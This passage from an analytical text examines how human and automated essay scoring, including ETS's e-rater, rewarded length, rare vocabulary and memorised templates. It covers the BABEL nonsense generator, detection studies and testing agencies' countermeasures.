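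Williams's *Re-Evaluating Evaluating* reported an experiment on essay style in 1978, long before the SAT essay. Joseph Williams and Rosemary Hake gave English teachers pairs of essays with the same content in two styles. One used plain verbs, and the other turned the verbs into nouns. In an invented example, "The committee decided to close the library" becomes "The committee came to a decision in regard to the closure of the library," which has twice as many words. Most of the teachers gave the wordier essays higher grades, though probably none would have recommended the style to a student. The researchers repeated the test in several settings, and in one of them they slipped their essays into a real statewide examination.

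Their full study appeared in 1981. According to a summary on a course blog, *Week 2 review* (2015), the essays in each pair matched even in their handwriting and spelling mistakes. High-school teachers preferred the wordy version whether the content was good or bad. College composition professors preferred it only when the content was good, and otherwise seemed to take the wordiness as an attempt to hide a lack of substance. This is good evidence that wordiness can raise marks. But the wordy essays also sounded more formal and learned, so the teachers may have been rewarding tone rather than length.

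Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay*, studied length in nearly 2,400 essays that ETS readers had marked. Secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland had written the essays in English in 30 minutes. The students' English grades, their reading and listening scores, their confidence in their writing and some background facts together explained 38% of the variation in marks. Adding length raised this to 62%. Length was evidently much more closely related to the marks than to the students' general English. The extra 24 percentage points may include a reward for length, but also writing ability that reading and listening tests don't measure.

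In a second study, 84 trainee teachers each marked nine essays from a set of 45. The researchers chose short, medium and long essays to which the ETS readers had given the same marks. These are the trainees' average marks:

| ETS readers' mark | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The trainees marked the longer essays lower, especially the weak ones. They may have disliked length, or the ETS readers may have rewarded it. If the ETS readers did, a long essay with a 2 would really be worse than a short essay with a 2, and an unbiased marker would put it lower. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that novices would be less biased than trained experts. That seems to overrate training, since they also cite two comparisons in which experienced raters' marks followed length slightly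 more closely than novices' did. Each figure in the table is based on only five essays, so a few odd essays could also account for some of the differences.

### Marking by word count

Length also makes agreement with human readers weaker evidence for scoring programs. On the same assumption as before, a formula based on length would have come within a point of the readers' average mark on about 86% of the SAT essays, which fits Attali and Burstein's warning about agreement figures. Such a formula would not be a valid test of writing, because a student could get any mark by typing enough words.

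Readers disagree partly at random, so no program can match a single reader's marks perfectly. If counting words achieves most of the possible agreement, a program that evaluated an essay's argument could achieve only slightly more, even though only that program could detect an essay that made no sense. Chodorow and Burstein's *Beyond Essay Length* (2004) found that the 1999 version of ETS's e-rater explained little of the variation in readers' marks beyond what length alone could predict. A 2001 version depended less on length and more on vocabulary and topical content.

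A program trained on human readers' marks can learn to reward length even if the readers did not. If better writers write more, length helps to predict the marks, and a regression will give it a positive weight unless other features already carry the same information. Padding an essay then raises the program's score even if it would not raise a reader's. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite research on a national American writing test, which found that e-rater models weighted length more heavily than human raters did.

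### Facts that didn't matter

SAT readers also had to ignore factual errors that did not affect the quality of the writing. The official guide gave examples, including a student who writes that "The American Revolution began in 1842". One sample essay with a perfect 6 said the Civil War started with two shots at Fort Sumter in late 1862. The actual bombardment took place a year and a half earlier and involved several thousand shots. A College Board test specialist told Winerip that anxious students write badly, and that the College Board did not want a missing date to stop them. The policy was humane, and like the state officials who would not hold students responsible for content, the College Board was trying to test writing, not knowledge. But students could earn as much credit for an invented fact as for a true one, and could produce it faster.

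Perelman advised students to write as much as possible and include plenty of facts, "even if they're made up". Winerip's article appeared on 4 May 2005, three days before the second test date. Emily Rackleff, a student in Oregon, told Salon that she and her friends heard about the finding on the way to that test, "so we all tried to write as much as possible". Before the first test, a vice-president of the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, had told Education Week that students could easily learn a formula for the essay. One coach found that Florence Nightingale would fit any question. Klein advised students to write at least a page and a quarter and to prepare a literary example that suited several themes. She suspected that readers preferred such examples to personal stories, though the rules treated the two as equally good. Kobrin and colleagues found that essays in the first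 person scored slightly lower on average, 6.9 against 7.3, but this doesn't show that the personal stories caused the difference.

Perelman later tested the advice on real readers. Todd Balf reported in a New York Times Magazine article, reprinted in University of Colorado Boulder's *Derek Briggs cited in New York Times Magazine for SAT prep research* (2014), that Perelman coached 16 students who were retaking the test after receiving mediocre essay scores. He told them to supply details without worrying about accuracy, to use words such as "plethora" and "myriad", and to include two or three quotations from famous people, relevant or not. By Perelman's account, 15 of the 16 then scored above the 90th percentile.

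Unreliable scoring can hardly explain 15 scores in the top tenth, although it does mean that students with disappointing essay scores tend to do better the next time anyway. The result is the best evidence that coaching could raise human readers' marks by means that had little to do with writing well. But it is Perelman's own report, has no comparison group, and doesn't show which piece of advice worked. The students may also have learned something useful about supporting a point with details. The College Board maintained on its website that there were "no shortcuts to success on the SAT essay" (quoted in Malady's *The SAT writing test teaches students how not to write*).

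### The new essay and its end

David Coleman, soon to be president of the College Board, read about Perelman's work and met him for two hours in July 2012. Perelman objected to asking students for an instant opinion on something they had never thought about, not to having an essay. In 2005, he had proposed in the Los Angeles Times' *New SAT* that students write two substantial essays over a day.

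The redesign that Coleman announced in March 2014 partly achieved this. From spring 2016 the essay was optional and scored separately, and students had 50 minutes to write it, according to ISM's *The New SAT Exam* (2014). They read a passage and explained how its author used evidence, reasoning and style to persuade an audience. Coleman justified the task by saying that people analyse source materials every day in college and at work. He also called unequal access to test preparation a problem, and said in a statement quoted by Education Next's *Behind the Headline* (2014) that success should come from years of learning rather than "last-minute tricks or cramming".

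Readers of the new essay had the passage, so they could recognise an invented quotation from it, and prepared examples such as Florence Nightingale were much less useful. But the question was the same every time, and students could give one middle paragraph of a five-paragraph essay to each of the features it listed: evidence, reasoning and style. A spokesman for FairTest told Education Week that the new SAT would remain open to expensive coaching. Fortune's *The real reason behind the SAT revamp* (2014) attributed the changes more to competition from the ACT, a rival admissions test that had overtaken the SAT in popularity.

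In January 2021 the College Board announced that it would drop the optional essay after that June's test, except in some states that gave the SAT during the school day. It said that students had other ways to show how well they could write, that the rest of the SAT would still test writing and editing, and that the pandemic had sped up its efforts to reduce the demands on students, but it did not mention essay length or coaching.

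## Nonsense essays from the BABEL generator, 2014 to 2020

Most of the writers who fooled e-rater in 2001 were specialists, and defenders of automated scoring often replied to such demonstrations that experts could fool a program but students could not. Perelman explains in *BABEL Generator* that he tested this claim by using a computer program, less intelligent than any student, to write essays. If a program that understood nothing could earn high marks, the scoring did not require understanding.

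Perelman built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, in 2014 with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard. The team met once a week, and Perelman reports that they finished the program in four weeks because the scoring engines were much less sophisticated than they had expected.

### How the generator worked

The user types in one to three keywords from the essay question, and BABEL produces about 500 words of nonsense. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, a study by two ETS researchers and a colleague at Hunter College, traces the method to the Dada Engine, a program that generates random text from a grammar. A grammar here is a set of rules for building sentences and filling their empty slots. An invented rule might be:

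> Although [keyword] will always [verb] the [noun], it remains [adjective] to [noun].

If the keyword is "homework", this rule could produce "Although homework will always placate the constellation, it remains vociferous to thrift." With 50 words available for each of the four other slots, it can produce $50^4$, or 6.25 million, different sentences. Nearly all are grammatical, but they make sense only by chance.

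BABEL generated the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration" in an essay on theatre that e-rater gave a 6, the top score. The sentence's eight words average almost seven letters, compared with four to five in ordinary English.

The team took most of its targets from Attali and Burstein's published description of e-rater's second version. Long, rare words raised the values of the two vocabulary features. Ready-made sentence patterns limited errors, and e-rater could identify paragraphs with stock transitions as the parts of an essay. BABEL also used synonyms of the keywords, so an essay about holidays also mentioned vacations.

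BABEL sometimes left out "a" or "the", but e-rater often missed these errors. Studies that Perelman cites found that Criterion, ETS's classroom version of e-rater, detected only about 40% of article errors and 25% of preposition errors.

BABEL's essays got high scores from all four engines the team could try: e-rater, LightSide, My Access (a classroom version of IntelliMetric), and EASE, which MIT had developed for the online course provider edX. The detailed results are for e-rater, but Curmudgucation's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays* mentions that an essay generated from the keyword "privacy" scored 5.4 out of 6 on one scoring product.

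Perelman did not test a fifth engine, Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor. In 2012 the reporter Michael Winerip had asked Pearson to give him access, and a Pearson executive refused because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work". ETS had let Perelman use e-rater in the past, but by his account it later insisted on the right to review anything he wrote about the research and to remove all mention of ETS. He called this censorship, which ETS denied. He tested e-rater by paying to use ScoreItNow, a GRE practice site, as any student could.

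### Thirty-eight essays on a practice site

ScoreItNow offered practice versions of both GRE writing tasks, the issue question and the argument question. E-rater accepted longer essays than BABEL normally wrote, so Perelman generated two texts from the same keywords and randomly interleaved their paragraphs. This gave him essays of up to 999 words. E-rater scored 38 of his essays from 1 to 6, with these results:

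| Length in words | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481 to 558 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 621 to 946 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 955 to 998 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Sixteen essays got a 6, and 14 of these had between 950 and 999 words. Across all 38 essays, word count and score correlate at .74. Longer student essays may score higher partly because better writers write more, but this can't explain the BABEL results, since a long piece of nonsense is no better than a short one. The experiment therefore comes close to the missing padding experiment on the SAT, except that a program scored the essays instead of human readers. Perelman didn't choose the lengths at random, and the longer essays, unlike the shortest, interleaved two nonsense texts, but this hardly improves the writing.

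ETS's program may have rewarded extra paragraphs as well as extra words. In the 2006 design, a fourth main point added nothing to the organisation score. Perelman describes organisation as simply the number of parts in an essay, and development as their average length. If that was true of the version he tested, ETS had dropped the limit on main points, and mixing in a second essay's paragraphs would have kept raising the score. He contrasts BABEL's results with those of the 271-word Gettysburg Address, which got only 2s and 3s when Mark Shermis, an advocate of automated scoring, ran it through several early programs.

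Scores also differed little between the two tasks. BABEL's essays averaged 5.4 on the issue question and 5.3 on the argument question, although the argument question asked for an analysis of a specific argument and BABEL had only a few keywords to work from.

E-rater rejected one other essay, of 1,071 words, because it was too long. The site never warned that an essay made no sense. Its comments on top-scoring nonsense included praise for "a clear and insightful position on the issue", which reads like the site's standard description of a 6. A student using the site to practise might have believed the praise.

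### ETS tries its own tricks

At about the same time, ETS researchers studied gaming in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (Bejar, Flor and colleagues, 2014). To imitate a candidate who has memorised a list of impressive synonyms, they randomly chose up to 5% of the words in GRE essays and replaced them with longer, rarer ones. According to Cahill and colleagues, 80 to 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score.

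Perelman objected that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. The limit mattered because e-rater's main vocabulary feature, NWF_MEDIAN, seems from its name to have used the median, the middle value when an essay's words are ranked from common to rare. Changing ten words can move the median by at most ten places in that ranking. BABEL used rare words throughout, so it could move the median much further.

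The result may also hide a small gain for many candidates. Changing words would nearly always change an unrounded score slightly, so the scores that stayed the same were presumably rounded to whole numbers. If the new words raised every unrounded score by 0.15, only about 15% of essays would round to a higher whole number, and the other 85% would show no change. A gain of 0.15 points is small, but candidates would get it by changing words without improving the essay.

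Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a general way to measure how easily an engine could be gamed. An ETS patent, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines*, sets out the calculation. The researcher scores $N$ responses, applies a trick $s$ to each response $R_i$, and scores them again. The susceptibility is the average gain:

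$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Score}(s(R_i)) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Score}(R_i).$$

Each response is compared with its own altered version, so a gain can't come from better writers using the trick more. This comparison also reveals a weakness that agreement with human readers on ordinary essays would miss. A program can score both versions in moments, but using people would be slow and expensive because they would have to mark every response twice without recognising the second version.

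The patent gives results for three engines on ten questions. The researchers repeated the response up to two extra times, added up to 30 words from the question, and added up to 30 academic words, trying these tricks alone and together. On four of the questions, the best combination raised one engine's average score by more than a point. Adding two extra copies of the response, with no other trick, raised that engine's scores by only 0.18 points on average. Researchers therefore need to test combinations as well as single tricks, although the number of combinations grows quickly as they add tricks.

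Higgins and Heilman tested three open-source engines that score short answers in their case study. Some simple tricks worked well, but the engines differed greatly, and the researchers concluded that nobody could predict an engine's susceptibility from its design alone. However, their measure can cover only tricks that a researcher has thought of. The tricks in the patent all altered a real answer, while BABEL wrote its essays without one to start from.

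### What e-rater gave a hundred thousand nonsense essays

To study BABEL, Cahill and colleagues chose 20 questions from each of five writing tasks, picked keywords by hand and generated at least 1,000 essays per question. The tasks came from a graduate admissions test, a test for entry to teacher training and a test of English. They report a total of 106,239 essays, but their figures for the five tasks add up to 109,211.

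The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5. This confirms Perelman's result with a larger sample than he could have afforded. The scores also match those of his five shortest essays, which were also around 500 words long. His 6s came mainly from essays almost twice that length.

A 2016 version added measures of grammaticality, coherence and the use of source material. It gave many more 3s on both graduate admissions tasks and on the opinion essay in the English test, but scores barely changed on the teacher-training task. Scores did not change at all on the other English task, which asked candidates to compare the arguments in two sources, and Perelman describes them as almost all 5s. This is the most damaging result in the ETS study, because BABEL generated its essays without either source and the new version was supposed to measure how well candidates used sources.

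None of the essays set off an advisory, a warning that an essay is unusual and its machine score may be unreliable. ETS had developed these over time in response to known problems, and they covered excessive repetition, copying from the question, straying off topic, extreme length and structures that e-rater could not divide into parts. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some advisories were more consistent than others at identifying essays that e-rater was likely to score differently from a human reader. The BABEL essays avoided them all, at least when they were not too long, because their sentences varied and they sounded roughly on topic.

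### Why the detector worked when the formula failed

Cahill and colleagues developed a new advisory by training a program to distinguish BABEL essays from real ones. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree classifies an essay through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether its vocabulary value is above a certain level. The tests used only features e-rater already calculated, so the detector had no new information about meaning.

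The researchers trained the detector on 80% of their BABEL and real essays and tested it on the rest. The test set contained 21,851 BABEL essays and 19,409 real ones, and the detector classified every one correctly. The real essays had a similar spread of e-rater scores to the BABEL essays, so the detector could not have succeeded just by flagging high scores.

To see which features gave BABEL away, the researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For any value $x$ of a feature, let $F_B(x)$ be the share of BABEL essays at or below that value, and $F_H(x)$ the share of human essays. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

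$$D = \max_x |F_B(x)-F_H(x)|.$$

It is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if their values don't overlap at all. The ranges below are for the five tasks.

| Feature | Difference between BABEL and human essays, $D$ |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary sophistication | 1.00 |
| Grammaticality | .97 to 1.00 |
| Lexical complexity | .97 to .99 |
| Collocations and prepositions | .93 to .99 |
| Organisation | .39 to .77 |
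| Development | .26 to .77 |
| Sentence variety | .17 to .43 |
| Mechanics errors | .21 to .37 |

BABEL's essays could pass for student work in organisation and mechanics, but not in vocabulary. The scoring formula was a weighted sum that gave more credit for higher values of a good feature, so the unusual vocabulary raised the score and could not count as evidence of nonsense. In the example of the two curfew essays, word rarity and word length had weights of .07 and .06, and each unit of the weighted average was worth 2.6 points. A student essay two standard deviations above average on both features would gain 0.7 points from them, and a nonsense essay five standard deviations above average would gain 1.7.

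The scoring formula's weights came from real students' essays, in which rarer words tended to accompany better writing. None of those essays had vocabulary as rare as BABEL's, so the formula kept raising the score as the words became rarer. A decision tree can instead learn a cut-off above which every essay in its training set came from BABEL, so the other program used the same extreme value to identify the essay as BABEL's.

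The training and test essays came from the same generator and answered the same 100 questions, so the perfect result shows that the detector recognised BABEL's style, but not that it would recognise other nonsense. Cahill and colleagues point out that BABEL's sentences are no more coherent if common words replace the rare ones. A generator that used plainer words might evade the detector, although it would lose some of the vocabulary credit that made BABEL successful. The advisory probably limits how far anyone can push this trick, but it does not affect a candidate whose word list keeps the essay within the range of ordinary writing.

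The researchers also tried a measure closer to the actual problem, which was that the words in a BABEL essay don't belong together. Using a model trained on 100 billion words of news, they represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts had similar vectors. They then averaged the similarity, measured by the cosine, over every pair of the essay's $n$ content words:

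$$\text{cohesion} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j).$$

BABEL essays averaged between .092 and .096 on the five tasks, and human essays between .103 and .135. The two groups barely overlapped on four tasks, with $D$ between .90 and .98. On the task with two sources, $D$ was only .60, so a cut-off strict enough to flag most BABEL essays would also have flagged many human essays. This measure is more general than the detector, but like e-rater's topic features it ignores word order, so scrambling the words of a sensible essay would not change its value.

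### Ninety flags in real exams

A detector can also harm honest candidates by flagging their essays, so Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 essays from real tests. The totals in their table add up to 90 flags, or about one essay in 4,800. Their abstract reports 76, which is the figure for the two-source task alone.

| Task | Real essays | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate test, issue | 70,874 | 1 |
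| Graduate test, argument | 71,023 | 1 |
| Teacher training | 10,749 | 0 |
| English test, opinion | 142,888 | 12 |
| English test, two sources | 139,122 | 76 |

Human readers had judged 58 of the 90 essays unscorable, usually because they were off topic or copied. They had given 31 a score of 1 and the remaining essay a 2. The advisory was therefore very unlikely to penalise a competent writer.

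One flagged essay, about a flatworm that has invaded Europe, seems to be an attempt at gaming, though not with BABEL. It is full of typing mistakes, and the writer calls the reading passage the "perusing entry" and says the worm has no "characteristic predators", presumably meaning natural ones. Somebody, or some program, appears to have taken a normal summary and replaced its words with bad synonyms, much as Bejar and colleagues had done on purpose. A learner who misremembered vocabulary might have written the same thing, but "perusing" for "reading" suggests a thesaurus.

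### Perelman's rejoinder

Perelman replied in 2020 that the advisory addressed a problem that did not exist and, in his view, mainly solved a public relations problem for ETS. Candidates can't run BABEL in an exam room, and its purpose was to demonstrate that e-rater rewarded length and rare words regardless of meaning, not to help them cheat. An advisory for BABEL's output left those rewards in place, so a student could still learn to write "undoubtedly and indubitably" where one adverb, or none, would do.

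Cahill and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They called BABEL an extreme case that students were unlikely to reproduce, and said that an essay with a little nonsense among reasonable sentences would be harder to detect. They also wanted better measures of meaning, not just more advisories. But they doubted that a partly nonsensical essay would fool e-rater as well, and cited the word-substitution study in support.

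Neither side had tested the students they were arguing about. BABEL showed that nonsense could score well, but it did not show that a nervous candidate could learn enough of its methods to gain anything in 30 minutes. The substitution study tested a trick that a candidate might manage, but it changed too few words to show much about what a determined candidate could do. Researchers could have coached some candidates in BABEL's methods, given others ordinary writing lessons, and compared the two groups' scores from e-rater and from human readers.

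Perelman also thought the system was unfair. ETS told GRE candidates that the scoring emphasised critical thinking and analytical writing, which e-rater could not measure. Candidates who could afford coaching would learn what e-rater did measure, while the rest would believe the official advice. The unfairness depends partly on whether the coaching works, but e-rater's features were easier to find in a test-preparation course than on ETS's page for candidates.

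ETS responded that a flagged essay in an important exam goes to another human reader, and e-rater's score doesn't count. The GRE already had a person reading every essay. Andreas Oranje, an ETS vice president, called e-rater "a check on the human reviewer" in an interview for *Automated test grading has moved way past Scantron bubble sheets* (Scott, 2020). He said that ETS would not tolerate a gap of more than about 1.5 points on a six-point scale, and that 5 or 10% of essays might need another reader, depending on the exam. He also said that a system that was easy to game was "obviously not a very good system", but that how good it needed to be depended on its purpose.

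This is a good defence against BABEL, but smaller deceptions could still raise the final score somewhat, as in 2001. Under the GRE rules that Perelman quotes, the final score is the average of the human's and e-rater's scores when the two closely agree. If padding and long words raise e-rater's score from 4 to 5 while the human reader still gives the essay a 4, the candidate could get 4.5.

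## Memorised templates in admissions and English tests, 2012 to 2026

Candidates could not take BABEL into an exam room, but they could take sentences they had learned by heart. A template is a set of such sentences, with gaps for words from the question. Here is an invented opening paragraph:

> The role of [topic] in modern society has provoked heated debate. Although critics raise some understandable objections, I firmly believe that the advantages of [topic] outweigh the disadvantages, because it broadens our horizons and prepares us for the challenges of the future.

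A candidate could use this template for space exploration, homework or city life. It states a position, links its clauses with "although" and "because", includes some long words and has no grammatical errors. E-rater had a feature for most of these things, and a human reader with a rubric could give credit for a clear position and varied sentences. On the GRE, the template lacks a reason specific to the topic. On an English test such as the TOEFL, which ETS runs for university applicants who are not native speakers, it doesn't show that the candidate can write such sentences unaided.

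The teacher who runs TOEFL Resources, a website about the test, explains how coaches build templates. The candidate starts a body paragraph by claiming that the topic "can improve our overall physical condition", then adds a memorised sentence about the importance of health. Similar pairs cover careers, creativity and relationships, and five or six of them are enough for most questions. With one pair in each of two body paragraphs, 15 to 20% of the essay is in perfect English. More memorised text would increase the risk of the essay being flagged as off-topic.

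Even this much could help with a program that measures errors per word. Suppose a candidate adds error-free memorised sentences that make up a share $t$ of the finished essay. The number of errors stays the same while the number of words grows by a factor of $1/(1-t)$. Under e-rater's 2006 formula, each of the four error features then rises by

$$-\ln(1-t),$$

which is 0.22 if a fifth of the essay is memorised and 0.69 if half of it is. The gain is the same whether the candidate's own sentences contain three errors or thirty.

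### The gap for candidates from mainland China

The main evidence that templates worked in real exams is indirect. In a 2012 study, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared e-rater's GRE scores with human readers' scores by gender, ethnicity and country, and they summarise the results in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2014). The averages were close for most groups, but on the issue question, candidates from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human readers.

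Researchers usually express such a gap in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{average e-rater score} - \text{average human score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

Here $d$ was 0.60, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.75. If scores follow a normal curve, a gain of 0.60 standard deviations would move an average candidate above about 73% of the group. The gap was over half a standard deviation but slightly under half a point, although Perelman describes it as over half a point.

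A second ETS team found nearly the same gap in GRE essays from 2009 and 2010. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, include these results for the issue question:

| Where candidates took the test | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
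| South Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | 0.02 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |

Bridgeman and colleagues suggested that coaching schools in mainland China might be responsible, because they encouraged candidates to memorise large chunks of general, grammatical text. A human reader who noticed the text was slightly off topic would give it a low score, while e-rater would reward its grammar and structure. The comparison with Taiwan supports this explanation, since candidates there mostly speak the same language as those on the mainland but presumably don't attend the same coaching schools. The researchers also noted that the gap was smaller on the argument question, where general text is harder to fit in.

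Another explanation, from Perelman, is that e-rater missed many of the errors Mandarin speakers make. Mandarin has no equivalent of "a" and "the", and e-rater was poor at detecting errors in articles and prepositions. It was much better at spotting non-standard verb forms, which Perelman thinks is why it scored African American candidates lower than human readers did, at 3.1 against 3.3 on the argument question.

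Errors that e-rater missed probably contributed to the gap, but they can't easily explain it alone. Candidates in Taiwan should have made much the same errors, yet e-rater gave them no advantage. Better writing doesn't seem to be the reason, because human readers scored them lower than they scored candidates from the mainland.

The essays fit a mixture of the two explanations. On the issue question, candidates in mainland China wrote longer essays than GRE candidates overall, with higher scores for organisation and vocabulary but more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. A candidate who memorised a framework and wrote the rest in weak English would produce an essay like this, but so would one who had memorised no sentences and whose teacher had recommended long essays and a list of impressive words. The comparison with Taiwan can't separate these possibilities, since either kind of coaching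 might have been more common on the mainland.

The second team also asked five expert readers to rescore some of the essays on which e-rater and the original readers had disagreed most. These included 90 issue essays from China. Their comments suggested that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, gave too much credit for length and occasionally gave too little for content. Haswell, Donnelly and colleagues (2012), in *An Annotated Bibliography of Writing Assessment*, note that Bridgeman and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about well-organised essays with poor grammar. Because the rescored essays were chosen from the most extreme disagreements, they show ways e-rater could go wrong but not how often each cause was responsible.

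Ramineni and Williamson (2018) published a fuller version of this analysis in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*. They thought part of the difference came from how the scores were combined. E-rater added up weighted features, while human readers seemed to follow conditional rules. For example, an essay that deserves 5 each for organisation and vocabulary but 2 each for grammar and content gets 3.5 from an equally weighted average. A reader who gives no essay with so little content more than 2 would give it a 2. Templates are well suited to adding up features because they supply a lot of what is easy to memorise, which can make up for what is missing.

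### Does shell language fool human readers?

ETS researchers define "shell" as the language that organises an argument's claims and evidence, as distinct from the claims and evidence themselves (Madnani, Heilman and colleagues, 2012, *Identifying High-Level Organizational Elements in Argumentative Discourse*). Examples include "The argument states that" and a sentence saying that the argument looks reasonable at first but contains "some logical mistakes". The definition applies whether the writer memorised a phrase in a coaching class, picked it up from reading or composed it on the spot.

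To find shell automatically, Madnani and colleagues wrote 25 patterns, such as "I" followed by an optional "totally" or "strongly", a verb of agreement and "with the author". They combined these with a statistical model that identified words common in persuasive essays on many topics but less common in general English. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* (2013), Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues then ran a shell detector on more than 200,000 GRE essays and chose some for rescoring. They found no evidence that shell had affected the original scores. The new scores were lower, but the researchers attributed this to general leniency in the original marking.

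ETS's training of readers may explain the result. In passages quoted by TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, Ramineni and Williamson report that GRE readers often saw shell in essays from China. The readers neither rewarded nor punished it, as they had been trained to do, and looked for original ideas in the rest of the essay. Some thought candidates used it cleverly to improve an essay's structure. E-rater had no such training, and Ramineni and Williamson thought it "may be overscoring" essays with a lot of shell.

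The readers also said that shell was especially common on the argument question. This weakens one of the original reasons for the memorisation hypothesis, which was that the gap between e-rater and human readers was smaller on that question, supposedly because memorised text was harder to use there. A more direct test would be to delete the memorised sentences from a sample of essays, rescore the essays, and see how much of the gap disappears.

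### Keeping the advantage out of the final score

When ETS evaluated e-rater for the GRE, it decided against averaging human and machine scores because of the gap for China. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, ETS used e-rater only as a check. If its rounded score differed at all from the first reader's, a second person read the essay, and only human scores counted. The GRE rules that Perelman quoted in 2020 averaged the two scores when they closely agreed, so ETS had apparently dropped this protection by then. With averaging, a gap of 0.45 points adds about 0.22 to the group's average score.

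The TOEFL averaged human and machine scores from the start of this period. The gap for candidates from China was smaller there, at 0.25 standard deviations, but ETS used another reader only if the scores differed by at least 1.5 points on a five-point scale. TOEFL Resources calculates that a candidate whose scores differed by just under that limit on one of the two writing tasks could gain about 2.25 points out of 30 for the writing section, the most possible without another reading. ETS had also licensed e-rater to KMF, a Chinese test-preparation website, where candidates could try different ways of writing and see which ones it scored higher.

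As further precautions on the GRE, ETS used software to look for passages very similar to those in another candidate's essay, and made questions more specific so that a general essay would not answer them. For example, candidates might have to discuss the strongest objections to their position as well as give an opinion. In trials with more than 17,000 essays, e-rater agreed with human readers about as well on these questions as on the old ones. But ETS used one scoring model for all six versions of the issue question, so the model did not take into account which instruction the candidate had received. The human reader had to notice if an essay ignored the objections.

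### Pearson adds human experts

Computers did nearly all the scoring on the Pearson Test of English (PTE) Academic, which candidates take for university admission and visas. Its essays are scored by the Intelligent Essay Assessor, the engine that Perelman could not get permission to test. For a time, people saw only responses that the computer had flagged as anomalous. Pearson then began having people check the content of responses to two speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture. TOEFL Resources' *The PTE Now Has Human Raters* links this change to "templated responses", a term that Pearson's presenter used at least 37 times in one webinar.

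In July 2025 Pearson (2025) announced that AI would work alongside human experts "to better detect copied or unoriginal responses". The change applied to tests from 7 August. Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* lists seven question types, including the essay, whose content an expert now reviews. For the essay, the expert also reviews development, structure and coherence, and range of language, which are the qualities that a good template imitates best. People still don't judge pronunciation or fluency in the speaking tasks, which Pearson presents as protection against accent bias.

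The guide also gives no marks at all to a response that scores zero for content. A response scores zero for content if it fails to deal properly with the question because of "significant amounts of pre-prepared/memorized material". Fluent sentences can't make up for this, as they could if the total were a weighted sum of the separate scores. On the image task, if the first person disagrees with the computer, a second person decides.

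TOEFL Resources' *More on Templates and Human Raters* summarises a Pearson article about the software behind the earlier checks. The software scored each response from 0 (no sign of gaming) to 1 (strong evidence of gaming), based on its similarity to known templates, how densely it used them, how much original content it had and how coherent it was. Pearson collected the templates by searching the web and social media, and showed raters the software's results to help them judge content. This probably helped raters recognise templates they had never seen before. However, a rater who agreed with the software was not giving an independent opinion, and might have accepted the same response without the warning.

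Neither Pearson's announcement nor its *Updates to PTE Academic* gives the number of responses that lose marks for memorised material, or the share of those decisions that are wrong. Searching a database for matching text will also miss some templates. TOEFL Resources describes students who pay well-known coaches for a personal template that nobody publishes or reuses. Such searches are therefore most likely to catch candidates who took a free template from the internet.

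Coaching companies adapted quickly. In *Perfect PTE Writing Score with New Structure*, the Australian company Vision Language Experts warned that templates full of "generic filler" would no longer work and offered "a flexible essay template" that candidates could combine with their own ideas. Its evidence was a good result on a mock test. If candidates do have to supply the ideas, though, the new rules have partly worked, and the template may now be little more than an essay plan.

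### Candidates who use common phrases honestly

Templates are harder to detect than BABEL's essays, which stood out for their strange vocabulary, because good templates consist of ordinary English. Everyone who learns a language memorises phrases such as "on the other hand", and two honest candidates may use the same sentence because they had the same textbook.

Madnani and colleagues' results show how blurred the boundary is. They tested their detector on 50 essays in which an experienced scorer had marked the shell. The detector found 67% of the shell, but the scorer had not marked 44% of the words it identified. A second trained person did only moderately better, finding 80% of the shell, with a little under a third of the identified words wrong. A stricter version of the detector was wrong on 24% of the words it identified, but found only 37% of the shell. These figures are for single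 words, and a candidate may not have memorised a phrase even if it was correctly identified as shell.

When fewer candidates use templates, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong. Suppose a detector catches 80% of essays that rely on templates and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 100 in every 1,000 candidates rely on templates, the detector flags 80 of them and 45 honest candidates, so 36% of the flags are wrong. If only 20 do, it flags 16 of them and 49 honest candidates, so about three-quarters of the flags are wrong.

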